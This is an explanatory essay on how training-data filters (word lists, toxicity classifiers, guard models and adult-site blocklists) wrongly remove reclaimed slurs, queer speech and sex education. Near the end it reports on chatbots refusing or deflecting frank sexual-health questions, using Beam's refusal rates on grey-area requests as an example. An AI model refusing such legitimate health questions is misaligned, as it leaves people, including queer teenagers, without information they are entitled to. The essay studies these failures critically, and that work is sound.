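The Hatebase matches have more to do with racism and misogyny, so a developer who wants to remove hatred would do better to start there. But "slave" appears in any history of slavery, "married to" appears in almost any biography, and "dyke" is both a slur that many lesbians have reclaimed and an ordinary word for a sea wall. Many of the Shutterstock matches for "dick" were probably also harmless, since every sentence in the samples mentioned a person and Dick is a man's name.

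Word lists meant to catch hatred tend to include the ordinary names of the groups that people hate. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives examples of sentences from a standard test set that contain commonly blocked words. The example for "gays" is a question about whether gay people lack political power, and the example for "sodomy" is a demand that gay people keep their "disgusting perversion" inside their closets. A list with both words would remove both sentences. Without "gays", the list would keep the first sentence and still remove the second, because it contains "sodomy". Taking words off the list helps with ordinary names, but not with a reclaimed slur, because the hateful and the friendly sentence contain the same word.

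### Who still uses word lists

C4 has been reused beyond its original purpose, and the effects of its word list have carried over. Orr reports that C4 later supplied 12.5% of the training text for LaMDA, a Google chatbot model, and Deas and colleagues note that several newer corpora include C4 before any further filtering. Developers who reuse C4 are relying on Shutterstock's choice of words, even though they don't run the list themselves.

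Many developers who build a corpus from raw web pages have stopped checking page text against a list of this kind. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that word rules like C4's "can easily result in medical and legal pages being blocked", and cites the C4 audit as a reason to avoid filters that might add bias. Its developers instead removed adult material by web address alone, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score based on words in the address, with more weight for more serious words. Checking addresses also saves time, because developers can discard a page before extracting its text.

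Dropping the word list did no visible harm to the model's general ability. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on RefinedWeb, which dropped the list, averaged 59.8% on a set of standard tests, and one trained on C4 averaged 59.6%. The two corpora differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence about the list, and the tests did not measure toxic output.

Word lists are still used to filter pages by web address. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took banned words and parts of words from RefinedWeb and the later corpus FineWeb, and removed pages whose addresses contained them. *FLUX* (2026) describes three lists for addresses. A word on the first list removes a page if it stands between hyphens or full stops, a word on the second removes it even inside a longer word, and words on the third remove it only if two of them appear. Requiring two matches makes sense for short, ambiguous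 words, because a rule that looked for "sex" inside longer words would remove the University of Essex's website.

An address rule is much less likely to remove a page that uses a slur in passing. The drag routine would stay in the data if it were on a site named after the bar, but a blog whose owner had proudly put the f-word in its name could lose every post.

Some developers still apply word lists to the page itself, particularly outside English. *Fietje* (2024), the report on a Dutch model, describes a rule as strict as C4's, with a list that includes the Dutch for "idiot" and "damn" and a Dutch slur for gay men. The list also includes "zak", which can be an insult but usually means a bag or a pocket. The report acknowledges that such words are ambiguous, but justifies the broad filter on the ground that the developers were further training an existing model, not building one from scratch.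 It says future versions will use a refined list and other measures, such as automatic classification.

*From Data to Device*, the July 2026 report on a German-first model, describes the clearest recent use of the Shutterstock list. Its developers ran the German and English versions of the list but dropped the one-match rule. They removed a page only if profane words made up more than 0.5% of its text (one word in 200).

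BLOOM's developers had used a similar idea earlier. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), they removed pages with high ratios of words associated with pornographic spam from ROOTS, the model's training corpus. This spam vocabulary was also a narrower target than all the words a stock-photo company would prefer not to suggest.

| Corpus or model | Where developers look for listed words | What removes a page |
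|---|---|---|
| C4 (2019) | Page text | One match |
| ROOTS (2022) | Page text | A high ratio of spam words |
| RefinedWeb (2023) | Address | A weighted score |
| *Fietje* (2024) | Page text | One match |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Address | One match |
| *FLUX* (2026) | Address | One or two matches, depending on the list |
| *From Data to Device* (2026) | Page text | More than one word in 200 |

This survey is incomplete, since many of the largest developers don't disclose their filters. The original list is also no longer maintained, according to *LDNOOBW V2*, an unofficial successor that merges it with other profanity lists from around the web, for a total of more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. Its compilers are still asking native speakers to review the words. Under a one-match rule, every extra word on a list raises $q$, so a developer who switched to the longer list would lose more pages,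 and more of the long ones.

The German threshold avoids this penalty on length. The filter would remove a 1,400-word page only if it had at least eight profane words, so it would keep a long memoir with one or two. In the one crawl for which the developers give figures, this step removed 33,421 of about 3.7 million pages, or 0.9%. That is far below C4's 7.6%, but the two rates are only roughly comparable, because the languages differ and the developers had already removed known adult sites.

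But a ratio still doesn't separate friendly use from hostile use. The filter would remove the drag routine if it ran to 600 words and used the f-word four times, but would keep a 2,000-word essay against gay people that used the word once.

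## Toxicity classifiers and reclaimed slurs

Developers use toxicity classifiers because, unlike word lists, they can take into account the words around a slur. A classifier learns from text that people have labelled, then gives new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The developer removes text that scores above a chosen threshold. In principle, a classifier could keep the drag performer's routine in the training data, but in practice many classifiers have learned to treat the slur itself as toxic.

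### From Wikipedia arguments to deleted sentences

*Dolma* (2024), the paper on the open corpus of that name, describes such a filter. The corpus's developers trained two classifiers, one for hate and one for "NSFW" (not safe for work) text, on comments published by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. They split web pages into sentences, scored each sentence and deleted those above the threshold. Where C4's word list would delete the whole drag routine, this filter might delete only the greeting and keep the jokes about the wig. But because it scores the greeting separately from the jokes, it can't use the context that would help most.

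The comments come from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about articles, according to the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Jigsaw had them labelled for toxicity and for subtypes such as obscenity, threats and identity attacks. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) describes how a closely related Wikipedia collection was labelled. About ten crowd workers rated each of 160,000 comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy" for the conversation. The paper counted a comment as toxic if at least three workers called it toxic and they outnumbered those who called it healthy. Its examples of toxic comments contain ordinary swearing and insults but no slurs. Labels like these record whether a remark would spoil a discussion among strangers, not whether it expresses hatred of a group.

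Dolma's developers built their classifiers with fastText, an open-source tool for training small models that are cheap enough to run on trillions of words. In its simplest form, a fastText classifier with two labels learns one weight for each word, averages the weights in a sentence and squeezes the result into a score $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}{n}$$

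Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the weights of the sentence's $n$ words. Positive weights push the score towards "toxic" and negative weights push it away. (Developers can also give weights to short runs of words.)

Suppose the f-slur has a weight of 20, "beautiful" has −4 and every other word has −2. "Good evening, my beautiful f-slurs" averages 2.0 and scores 0.88, while "Get out of town, you f-slurs" averages 1.67 and scores 0.84. The greeting gets a higher toxicity score than the threat because it is shorter and the negative weight of "beautiful" is too small to offset the slur's.

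Training produces large weights like this without anyone intending it. Suppose 100 of the training comments contain the f-slur and raters labelled 95 of them toxic. The raters may have been right every time, because people rarely use the slur affectionately on Wikipedia talk pages. The classifier learns a heavy weight on the slur because that weight predicts the labels very well. The developer then applies the classifier to a bar's website, where people may use the word differently than in Wikipedia arguments.

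Labeling adds a second problem. A rater who comes across a friendly use of a slur usually sees only the comment, not who wrote it or to whom. If the rater guesses that the author is an outsider and labels the comment toxic, the classifier loses one of the few examples that could have taught it that the slur can be friendly. A larger model that takes account of word order could learn that "my beautiful" changes the meaning of what follows, but only if the training labels reflected that change.

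### Choosing a threshold

The table below adds five more invented sentences, with invented scores.

| Sentence | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Good evening, my beautiful f-slurs" | Community | 0.88 |
| "Get out of town, you f-slurs" | Hateful | 0.84 |
| "Dyke night is back on Friday" | Community | 0.62 |
| "Gay people make me sick" | Hateful | 0.55 |
| A line from a safer-sex guide | Community | 0.30 |
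| "People like that shouldn't be allowed near children" | Hateful | 0.08 |
| "My husband and I married in the spring" | Community | 0.01 |

A developer can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold:

| Threshold | Hateful sentences missed (of 3) | Community sentences lost (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier wrongly gives the greeting a higher toxicity score than the threat. Adjusting the threshold can't correct this ranking, so any setting that removes the threat also removes the greeting.

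Real scores are less evenly spread. *Dolma* reports that they clustered near 0 and 1, so moving the threshold from, for example, 0.4 to 0.6 would probably have changed little. The developers tried a threshold of 0.4, which removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, and one of 0.0004, which removed between 29.1% and 34.9%.

The researchers then trained small models on each version, and the stricter filter generally led to better results on tests of general ability, such as science questions and common-sense reasoning. They still chose the looser threshold of 0.4 because the stricter filter would have left them with too little text. They said that future versions would start with more pages and filter more strictly. A developer with plenty of text may therefore have a reason unrelated to safety to filter strictly, and these tests would not show the loss of material such as a drag routine.

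### Tests on queer speech

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested classifiers directly on reclaimed slurs. They took tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles and made 109 of them into templates by removing the slur. To build the dataset, QueerReclaimLex, they filled the gap in each template with eight words in turn, including "queer", "dyke" and the f-slur. Six trans and non-binary annotators shared the work of judging whether each text was harmful, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author didn't.

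The annotators judged 15.5% of the texts harmful if the author belonged to the group and 82.4% harmful if the author was an outsider. Some of this gap comes from the annotators' instructions, in which most of the criteria for harm, including using a slur "in a pejorative way", applied only to outsiders.

Dorn and colleagues ran five systems on the texts: Perspective API, an open-source classifier called Detoxify, and three language models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral). For texts with in-group authors, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful ones, but only 18% of the texts it flagged were harmful. If it had flagged every text, 15.5% would have been harmful. These figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged about four in five of the harmless texts.

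When the annotators imagined that an outsider had written the texts, Perspective and Detoxify also missed more than half of those the annotators considered harmful. Each classifier gives a text the same score whoever wrote it, so it can be too harsh on a drag performer and too lenient on an outsider who uses the same words.

Dorn and colleagues also found that the choice of slur alone explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments, but at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores when the model had no information about the author. This is the study's most direct evidence that the models were reacting to the slur itself.

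Two of the paper's results look worse than they probably are. The researchers chose tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic, which biases the test against Detoxify and perhaps against similar classifiers. They also report that every system did worst on texts whose wording shows an in-group author, such as "some of us are actually really dumb", with a best F1 of only 0.24. But F1 falls when harmful texts are rare, and the published figures fit a count of just 15 harmful texts out of 464. If that count is right, GPT-3.5 still flagged roughly 60% of the harmless texts in this group, but that is lower than its overall rate of about 80%, so it seems to have made some use of the in-group wording.

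*SLAyiNG* matches corpus filtering more closely, because it tests Dolma's hate classifier on single sentences from Reddit, podcasts and film subtitles. All 3,405 sentences contain queer slang that annotators judged harmless, so every flag is an error. At a threshold of 0.5, the Dolma classifier flagged 7.81% of them. HateBERT, a larger neural classifier, flagged 31.16%.

The Dolma figure is only slightly above the share of all web text that Dolma's filters removed at the 0.4 threshold, although some of that web text really was hateful. This modest figure helps explain why *SLAyiNG* found no significant link between toxicity scores and how well a model trained on Dolma predicts queer slang. However, the errors were uneven. The Dolma classifier gave its highest toxicity scores to gay male slang, while HateBERT gave its highest to the slang of bisexual women. Reclaimed slurs scored highest among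 the terms, but some others scored as high, including "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly), "drag family" and "cunty", which is a compliment in drag slang. The public dataset leaves out 121 in-group sentences whose harmfulness the annotators were unsure of, which a classifier would be most likely to get wrong.

A smaller test in the same paper also includes harmful sentences, so it shows both false positives and false negatives. The counts below are calculated from the test's published precision and recall.

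| Classifier | Harmful sentences caught (of 395) | Harmless sentences flagged (of 395) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 116 | 25 |
| RoBERTa, trained on ToxiGen | 216 | 48 |
| Detoxify | 217 | 53 |
| HateBERT, trained on ToxiGen | 316 | 121 |

The Dolma classifier leaves most queer slang unflagged partly because it flags little text of any kind; it missed 71% of the harmful sentences. The classifier that caught the most hate also flagged nearly a third of the harmless slang, so a developer who replaced Dolma's filter with a more sensitive one could easily lose more community text.

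### Perspective API and the imagined outsider

Perspective API, a web service that Jigsaw built for publishers and platforms, scores text for qualities such as toxicity and identity attack. Dorn and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the algorithm that moderates comments for the *New York Times* rated tweets by contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists.

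Perspective has also influenced training corpora. *Dolma* notes that Google used it to identify toxic text in the training data for PaLM 2, a language model released in 2023. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining corpora, describes a classifier designed to reproduce Perspective's behaviour. Its developers trained it on 320,000 examples from Jigsaw's datasets and tested how closely its scores tracked Perspective's on 50,000 web documents. A classifier that does well on such a test has probably also copied Perspective's mistakes about reclaimed slurs.

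Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". Jigsaw is not helping customers move to a replacement. The closure will affect websites more than training corpora, because classifiers trained on Perspective's output or Jigsaw's comment data will keep working.

Chance and colleagues tested whether Perspective's scores are closer to annotators' judgments when the annotators imagine a post's author as an in-group member or as an outsider. For each of their 300 posts, they compared Perspective's identity-attack score with the share of annotators who wanted the post flagged as hate speech. If one annotator in six would flag a post and Perspective scores it 0.60, the gap is 0.43. They averaged these gaps separately for each imagined author.

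| Slur | Average gap, in-group author | Average gap, out-group author |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Perspective scores posts containing the n-word as if every author were an outsider, and it gave none of them a score below 0.40. Its scores for posts with the f-word fit neither set of verdicts well. For the b-word they fit both fairly well, perhaps because the b-word is now so common in ordinary speech.

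No single score could have matched both sets of verdicts. For the n-word, the annotators' two flagging rates were 30 percentage points apart, so the two average gaps must add up to at least about 0.30. Perspective's add up to 0.56, so much of its error didn't come from not knowing who wrote the posts. Some of the largest gaps involved posts that a well-informed reader could have understood from the text alone. One used the f-word to mean a cigarette, another paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname, and several repeated slurs while quoting someone else's abuse.

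These gaps are only a rough measure. They depend on the assumption that Perspective's score is the probability that a person would call the post hate speech, and each human probability comes from six to nine people who often disagreed.

### Do language models judge better?

Many platforms are now replacing classifiers like Perspective with language models, which can apply a written policy to a post. Some of these are guard models, which developers train specifically to label text as safe or unsafe under such a policy. A language model trained on a wide range of text might correctly interpret a drag performer's use of the f-slur, even if its training included no toxicity labels for that usage.

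In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested this on the same 300 posts. They compared four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) with four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), using Perspective as a baseline. Each system either classified the slur as reclaimed or derogatory, or gave an output that the researchers converted to one of those labels. They measured agreement with the annotators' majority vote using Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

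Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat the 59% accuracy of giving every post the same label, and only when the prompt included definitions. Guard models were no better as a group than general-purpose ones. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and almost every derogatory one as harmful. LlamaGuard also put reclaimed posts in its hate category, although its policy forbids text that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which doesn't describe friendly use of a slur.

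The definitions improved the performance of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma but worsened that of Llama and WildChat. ShieldGemma's F1 for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when the researchers added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation, but Chance and Chang conclude that it became no better at telling reclaimed posts from derogatory ones. The new line lowered the scores ShieldGemma gave to both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed ones and 0.06 for derogatory ones, which is much the same as raising the threshold. For example, if a reclaimed post fell from 0.60 to 0.47 and a derogatory post fell from 0.55 to 0.49, both would now pass at a threshold of 0.5. The larger fall for reclaimed posts may be a slight improvement, but an F1 of 0.64 is still below the 0.74 that a system would score by calling every post reclaimed.

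The test's design partly explains the low kappas. The majority vote comes from a question that told annotators to suppose the author was in-group, but the basic prompt didn't give the models that instruction. The researchers also counted every post that was not reclaimed as derogatory, which would include a post that used a slur to mean a cigarette. Annotators also agreed slightly less than chance would predict on whether the n-word was reclaimed (an alpha of −0.025), so the systems had almost no shared judgment to match. The poor kappas for the n-word, nearly all of them negative, are therefore weak evidence that the models misunderstood it. WildGuard still fails however one separates reclaimed from derogatory use, because it flagged every reclaimed post.

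All eight systems are also old by late-2026 standards, and today's leading models are far more capable. Among somewhat newer models, Claude 4.5 Haiku won MultiPRIDE's English task with a modest score, and GPT-5 Mini did better on a different task. *SLAyiNG* used GPT-5 Mini to judge whether a word such as "read" or "mother" had its queer sense in a given sentence, and the model reached an F1 of 0.78 against human labels.

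Better labels may matter as much as a better model. Tedeschini and Fasulo used fairly small models but trained them on examples labelled reclaimed or not reclaimed, instead of toxic or not toxic. Their system scored 0.85 in Italian and 0.70 in Spanish on MultiPRIDE's official test. Some of the Italian score probably came from memorised vocabulary, but a toxicity classifier can't learn to recognise reclaimed use at all, because its training labels don't mark it.

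### From moderating posts to filtering a corpus

Most of these studies concern moderation, where a platform decides whether a post stays up. The platform knows which account wrote the post, and the author can notice the removal and complain. A corpus developer usually has neither advantage. If a filter deletes the drag performer's greeting from a corpus, she won't find out and so can't report the mistake.

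Every post in Chance and Chang's test contains a slur, while most web pages contain none, so the error rates don't show how much of a whole corpus a classifier would remove. WildGuard's 100% error rate does suggest that it would remove nearly all of the reclaimed slurs. Even that is uncertain, because its developers built it mainly to spot harmful requests to a chatbot, not to assess tweets or web pages.

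Cost also limits the use of language models as filters. Running a large model over billions of pages is expensive, so developers may have it label a sample and then train a small classifier to reproduce the labels. *Detoxifying the Commons* describes a filter made this way, Celadon, for a corpus that consists mostly of digitised historical texts. It has about 140 million parameters and was trained on 600,000 samples labelled by Llama 3.1 8B.

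Chance and Chang tested a version of the same Llama model, and it was one of two models that got worse when they explained what reclamation was. Their result can't be used to estimate how often Llama mislabelled Celadon's samples, which were a different kind of text and came with different instructions. But if Llama labelled a friendly use of a slur as hateful, Celadon would have learned to do the same, and checking Celadon against Llama's labels would count the mistake as a correct answer.

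## Adult-content filters and sex education

Developers also filter out pornography, usually with different tools from those they use for hateful text. They block whole sites on a list, check the words in a page's web address, or run a classifier trained to detect sexual text. Each tool can misclassify sex education as pornography, because writing about anatomy, contraception, HIV prevention or sex between men requires many of the words used in pornography.

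### Why developers remove pornography

A developer with no moral objection to sex may still want to remove pornography from a corpus, because some sexual material is illegal, especially anything that sexualises children. Some countries ban sexual writing about children as well as images, and a text corpus can include such writing in captions, stories and forum posts. A crawler can't check anyone's age, so the easiest precaution is to exclude sites known for pornography.

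Other pages describe people who never agreed to appear on them. Someone might post intimate pictures with an ex-partner's full name and home town, and a model that memorised the text could repeat those details to strangers.

Developers also filter adult content to remove advertising spam. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* groups machine-generated spam with pornography as a significant part of the raw web, and a model learns little English from pages of video titles. Children use chatbots too, and a developer may hope that a model trained on less pornography is less likely to produce it for them.

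These are good reasons to remove pornography, but they don't apply to a guide to using condoms, and teenagers are among the people who most need one.

### A blocklist from Toulouse

Several corpora rely on Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017), a collection of site lists that Fabrice Prigent maintains. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which used the collection for the OSCAR web corpus, notes that schools usually use it to control internet access and that both people and robots add to it. In notes published in January 2020, Prigent credits a robot, outside databases and more than a dozen volunteers for the list of adult sites, warns that "mistakes may exist" and invites corrections by email. The adult list grew from about 2.1 million entries then to 4.6 million by October 2024, too many to check by hand.

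The collection separates sex education from pornography, with a category for sites that discuss sexual education and "can be misdetected as porn". But this category has only 20 entries, compared with 4,642,992 in the adult category. RefinedWeb's developers blocked ten categories, including adult, dating and chat sites, but not sexual education. Their filter therefore doesn't remove a site just for teaching people about sex, but it still removes a clinic's pages if a robot has wrongly put the clinic in the adult category.

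The developers ran the blocklist over 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million (0.73%). To find mistakes, they inspected every domain with more than 4,000 matches and removed fewer than 100 from the list, including blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites. At most about 1,500 domains can have had that many matches (6.04 million divided by 4,000), so the check covered no more than 0.03% of the list. This was a sensible way to recover a lot of text with little work, but a sexual health charity with 300 pages would never have been inspected.

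Some filters remove sex education by design. *Information about website categories*, from the security company Kaspersky, lists "Web pages about sex education" under adult content, alongside erotica, nudism and any discussion of sexuality in human relations. Microsoft describes teams of people who inspect sites for its own web filter, but inspection would not remove a sex-education page from a category defined to include it, as Kaspersky's is.

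Mistakes in a blocklist also spread from one corpus to the next. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes an English corpus from the company Hugging Face, whose developers filtered web addresses to reduce sexual and toxic content. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports the same step for other languages. *GneissWeb* (2025) starts from FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, so it lacks whatever FineWeb's blocklist removed.

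### Words in a web address

A list can't keep up with every new pornographic site, so RefinedWeb's developers also check the address itself, using three word lists that work much like the ones in *FLUX*:

| Level | Examples | What removes the page |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | "groupsex", "xvideos" | The word anywhere in the address, even broken up by dots or hyphens |
| Hard | "porn", "xxx", "orgy" | One match as a whole word |
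| Soft | "sex", "webcam", "escort" | Two matches |

The filter removes a page for soft words only if its web address contains two of them, so a clinic with "sex" in its address can stay in the corpus. The filter would remove health advice for escorts if the address contained both "sex" and "escort", and a parents' guide to talking with teenagers about porn if the address contained "porn" as a separate word.

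RefinedWeb's developers avoided classifying text partly because they feared bias against minorities. But to help compile their word lists, they looked at pages that ToxicBERT, a toxicity classifier, rated as unusually toxic. People chose the final words, which probably limited the bias this introduced.

### Classifiers that read the text

Filters based on web addresses miss pornography on general-purpose sites, whose addresses don't indicate sexual content. A classifier can catch it by scoring the text. *Dolma* describes its NSFW detector as removing only toxic text on sexual or obscene topics, "not sexual content in general".

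A detector that fit this description would keep both a sexual health guide and politely written erotica. But Dolma's detector may not fit it, because sexual words could get high weights from insulting comments, just as slurs do. A nurse's text that used those words would then score higher than it should.

*DataComp* (2023) shows how hard it is to choose a good threshold. It collected captioned images from the web and scored the captions with a multilingual version of Detoxify, which produces seven scores, including one for sexually explicit text. It discarded an image and its caption if any score exceeded 0.1. Some sexual captions still got through because the classifier struggled with innuendo, acronyms and some languages, but lowering the threshold further flagged many more acceptable captions.

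### One safer-sex guide, three filters

The gay men's health charity from the earlier invented examples publishes a 60-sentence guide to safer sex. The guide's web address includes the words "gay" and "sex", and three of its sentences name sex acts bluntly.

The guide passes the site list unless someone has put the charity in the adult category by mistake. It also passes the address check, which finds only one soft word, "sex". The same text would fail if the charity moved it to a section of its site called "escorts" and the filter matched that plural as well as "escort".

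Suppose a text classifier gives three blunt sentences in a sex education guide a score of 0.30 each. At Dolma's threshold of 0.4, all three would stay. At a threshold of 0.1, a filter that deletes single sentences would remove all three. The guide would lose only 5% of its text, but that might include the sentence explaining which acts need a condom. At the same threshold, a filter that deletes a whole page for one flagged sentence would remove the entire guide.

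A guide that passes all three checks can still be removed by a fourth, a word list. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers removed sites on the Toulouse blocklist from part of their web data and then applied C4's filters. Those filters include a word list that would remove the guide for a single mention of "sex".

Errors add up when developers stack filters like this. If three filters each wrongly removed 10% of health pages, and their mistakes were unrelated, about 73% of the pages (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would remain. In practice, the filters often react to the same words, so their mistakes overlap and the total loss would be somewhat smaller.

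### What school and library filters blocked

Schools and libraries had this problem long before AI developers did. In 2000, the US Congress passed a law that required schools and libraries to install pornography-blocking software to receive certain federal funds. In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (2002), Richardson, Resnick and colleagues measured how such software affected access to health information.

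Researchers imitated a teenager's web searches, 24 on health topics and six for pornography. They classified 2,467 of the resulting sites as health information, 516 as pornography and 1,004 as other. They then tested six filtering products that schools and libraries commonly used and one for home computers, each at two or three levels of strictness.

| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
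|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

The strictest setting blocked 17 times as many health sites as the mildest, but only four percentage points more pornography. In a sample like the study's, it would block about 560 more health sites and about 20 more pornographic ones. The choice of product mattered much less than the setting. At the mildest setting, the best product blocked 0.6% of health sites and the worst 2.3%.

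Losses were much higher for some searches about sexuality and homosexuality, such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". Even at the mildest setting, the products blocked about 10% of the health sites these searches returned. An average across all health topics makes this loss hard to see because most of those topics have nothing to do with sex.

KFF's *See No Evil* (2002), a summary of a study the health foundation commissioned, concludes that filters can block pornography without blocking much health information, as long as they aren't set to their most restrictive levels. Only one of the 20 school districts and library systems surveyed used the least restrictive setting, according to California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds*.

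The software is more than 20 years old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current filters. Some of the blocking at strict settings may also have been deliberate, since only the mildest setting was configured to block pornography alone. But the trade-off probably still applies, because most pornography is easy to recognise, and a filter that tries to catch the rest has to remove pages that increasingly resemble health advice. DataComp's developers faced the same trade-off when they lowered their threshold.

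### From a school computer to a corpus

A student who clicks on a blocked page needs that page or one like it, while a model can learn the same fact from any page that contains it. If a filter removed 10% of health pages at random, a fact that appeared on three of them would have a one in a thousand chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of being lost entirely. Thousands of pages explain how to put on a condom, so a model trained on a filtered corpus will almost certainly learn how.

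An adult-content filter may remove every page about an uncommon sexual practice if the practice's name triggers it, because each page has to use that name. Some advice is also scarce to begin with. Advice for a trans man who needs contraception while taking testosterone, for example, is likely to appear on far fewer pages than advice about condoms. The information most at risk is therefore information that few people write about and that they can't explain without explicit terms.

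A school filter also has a different purpose, which is to stop a child from seeing a page. A model can learn from a frank page without showing it to anyone, and its developer can train it to answer young users more cautiously. Corpus developers therefore have less reason than schools to choose a strict setting. However, unlike a librarian, who can unblock a page for one student, a developer cannot put a page back into the corpus after a model has finished training on it.

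### Missing knowledge and trained refusals

A chatbot may fail to answer a question about sexual health because it never learned the answer or because post-training taught it to refuse. Filtering the training data could cause only the first of these failures.

Researchers can distinguish missing knowledge from a trained refusal by testing the model before post-training, when it has learned only to continue text. They could give it the start of a sentence, such as "Latex condoms can tear if you use them with", and compare the probabilities it assigns to "oil-based lubricant", which is correct, and "water-based lubricant", which is wrong. If the model rates the correct ending as more likely but the finished chatbot won't answer the question, post-training caused the refusal. If it rates the wrong ending as more likely, it probably lacks the knowledge. Researchers would still have to train a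 second model on the unfiltered text to show that a filter caused that gap.

Developers may disclose little about how they filter adult content, as with Beam, an open-weight model from November 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more than 150 pages long, but its section on safety filtering mentions sexual content only in a phrase about removing "not safe for work (NSFW) content from the corpus". The section doesn't define the term or give a threshold or the amount removed, so readers can't tell from it whether a safer-sex guide would have stayed in the corpus.

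Quality filtering could also have removed sexual pages from Beam's corpus. Reflection AI recorded each web page's category in the Toulouse blocklist and the number of blocked words it contained, among dozens of other signals. It then searched for rules based on such signals that would remove pages a language model had rated as poor. The developers inspected examples of what each promising rule would remove before adopting it, which is a real safeguard. But they worked from samples of a few thousand pages, which may have included very little sex education.

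Reflection AI also checked its quality classifier on a small set of difficult pages, including "well-written documents on taboo subject matter". The classifier scored 0.91, where 1 means that it ranks every good page above every bad one and 0.5 is chance. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used educational subset of FineWeb, scored 0.52. That low score is a reason to check whether FineWeb-Edu's classifier rejects sex education, but it doesn't prove that it does, because the set also covers other kinds of mistakes.

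The report gives much more detail about refusals. Reflection AI tested Beam on 15 kinds of harmful request, including requests for adult sexual content such as pornography. Beam refused these or steered the conversation elsewhere 96% of the time, its highest rate for any kind of harm, compared with 86% for chemical weapons. Requests for erotica are probably easier to recognise, so the difference doesn't necessarily reflect the developers' priorities. Rates for the other open models on sexual content ranged from 50.5% to 92.2%.

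A question about safer sex should count as harmless, but the report gives results by subject only for harmful requests. Across all subjects, Beam answered 87.7% of clearly harmless requests but only 70.8% of those in a grey area, which the report describes as plausibly legitimate requests that may call for limited detail or safety advice. Many frank questions about sex would fit that description. These rates come from a test that concentrates on risky subjects and includes many attempts to trick the model. On a sample of ordinary chatbot prompts, Beam refused or steered away from only 3.4%.

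Post-training can substantially change how often a model answers harmless requests, even when the training corpus stays the same. Reflection AI trained a separate safety model from Beam's pretrained model and later merged what it had learned into the final version. The safety model's rate of answering harmless requests fell by 10.5% in relative terms during reinforcement learning, then recovered by 9.9% during the merger. So if Beam refused to explain HIV prevention to a gay teenager, the refusal alone would not be evidence that a corpus filter had removed the explanation.

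## Which people the filters remove most often

Researchers have mostly tested word lists, toxicity classifiers and adult-content filters on different text, so the filters' error rates are hard to compare. Two audits ran several filters over the same web pages and checked whom the flagged sentences mentioned. Both found that a list of mostly sexual words flags mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The second audit also reported a large gap between transgender and cisgender (not transgender) people, but the way it calculated its rates makes this gap hard to interpret.

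### Seven filters and 128,000 names

The comparison of the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists described earlier was part of a larger audit by Stranisci and Hardmeier. They took five samples from Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English pages. Software picked out people's names and matched them to Wikipedia articles, then to a database of 10.8 million people that records gender, birthplace and occupation. An average sample had about 128,000 mentions, and 79% of these were of men.

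The study covered two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters. One of the classifiers, profanity-check, is an open-source tool that developers had used on an earlier corpus called the Pile. One quality filter compares pages with Wikipedia, and the other compares them with OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The table shows the share of mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" is the study's own category and includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

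| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
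| Quality, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

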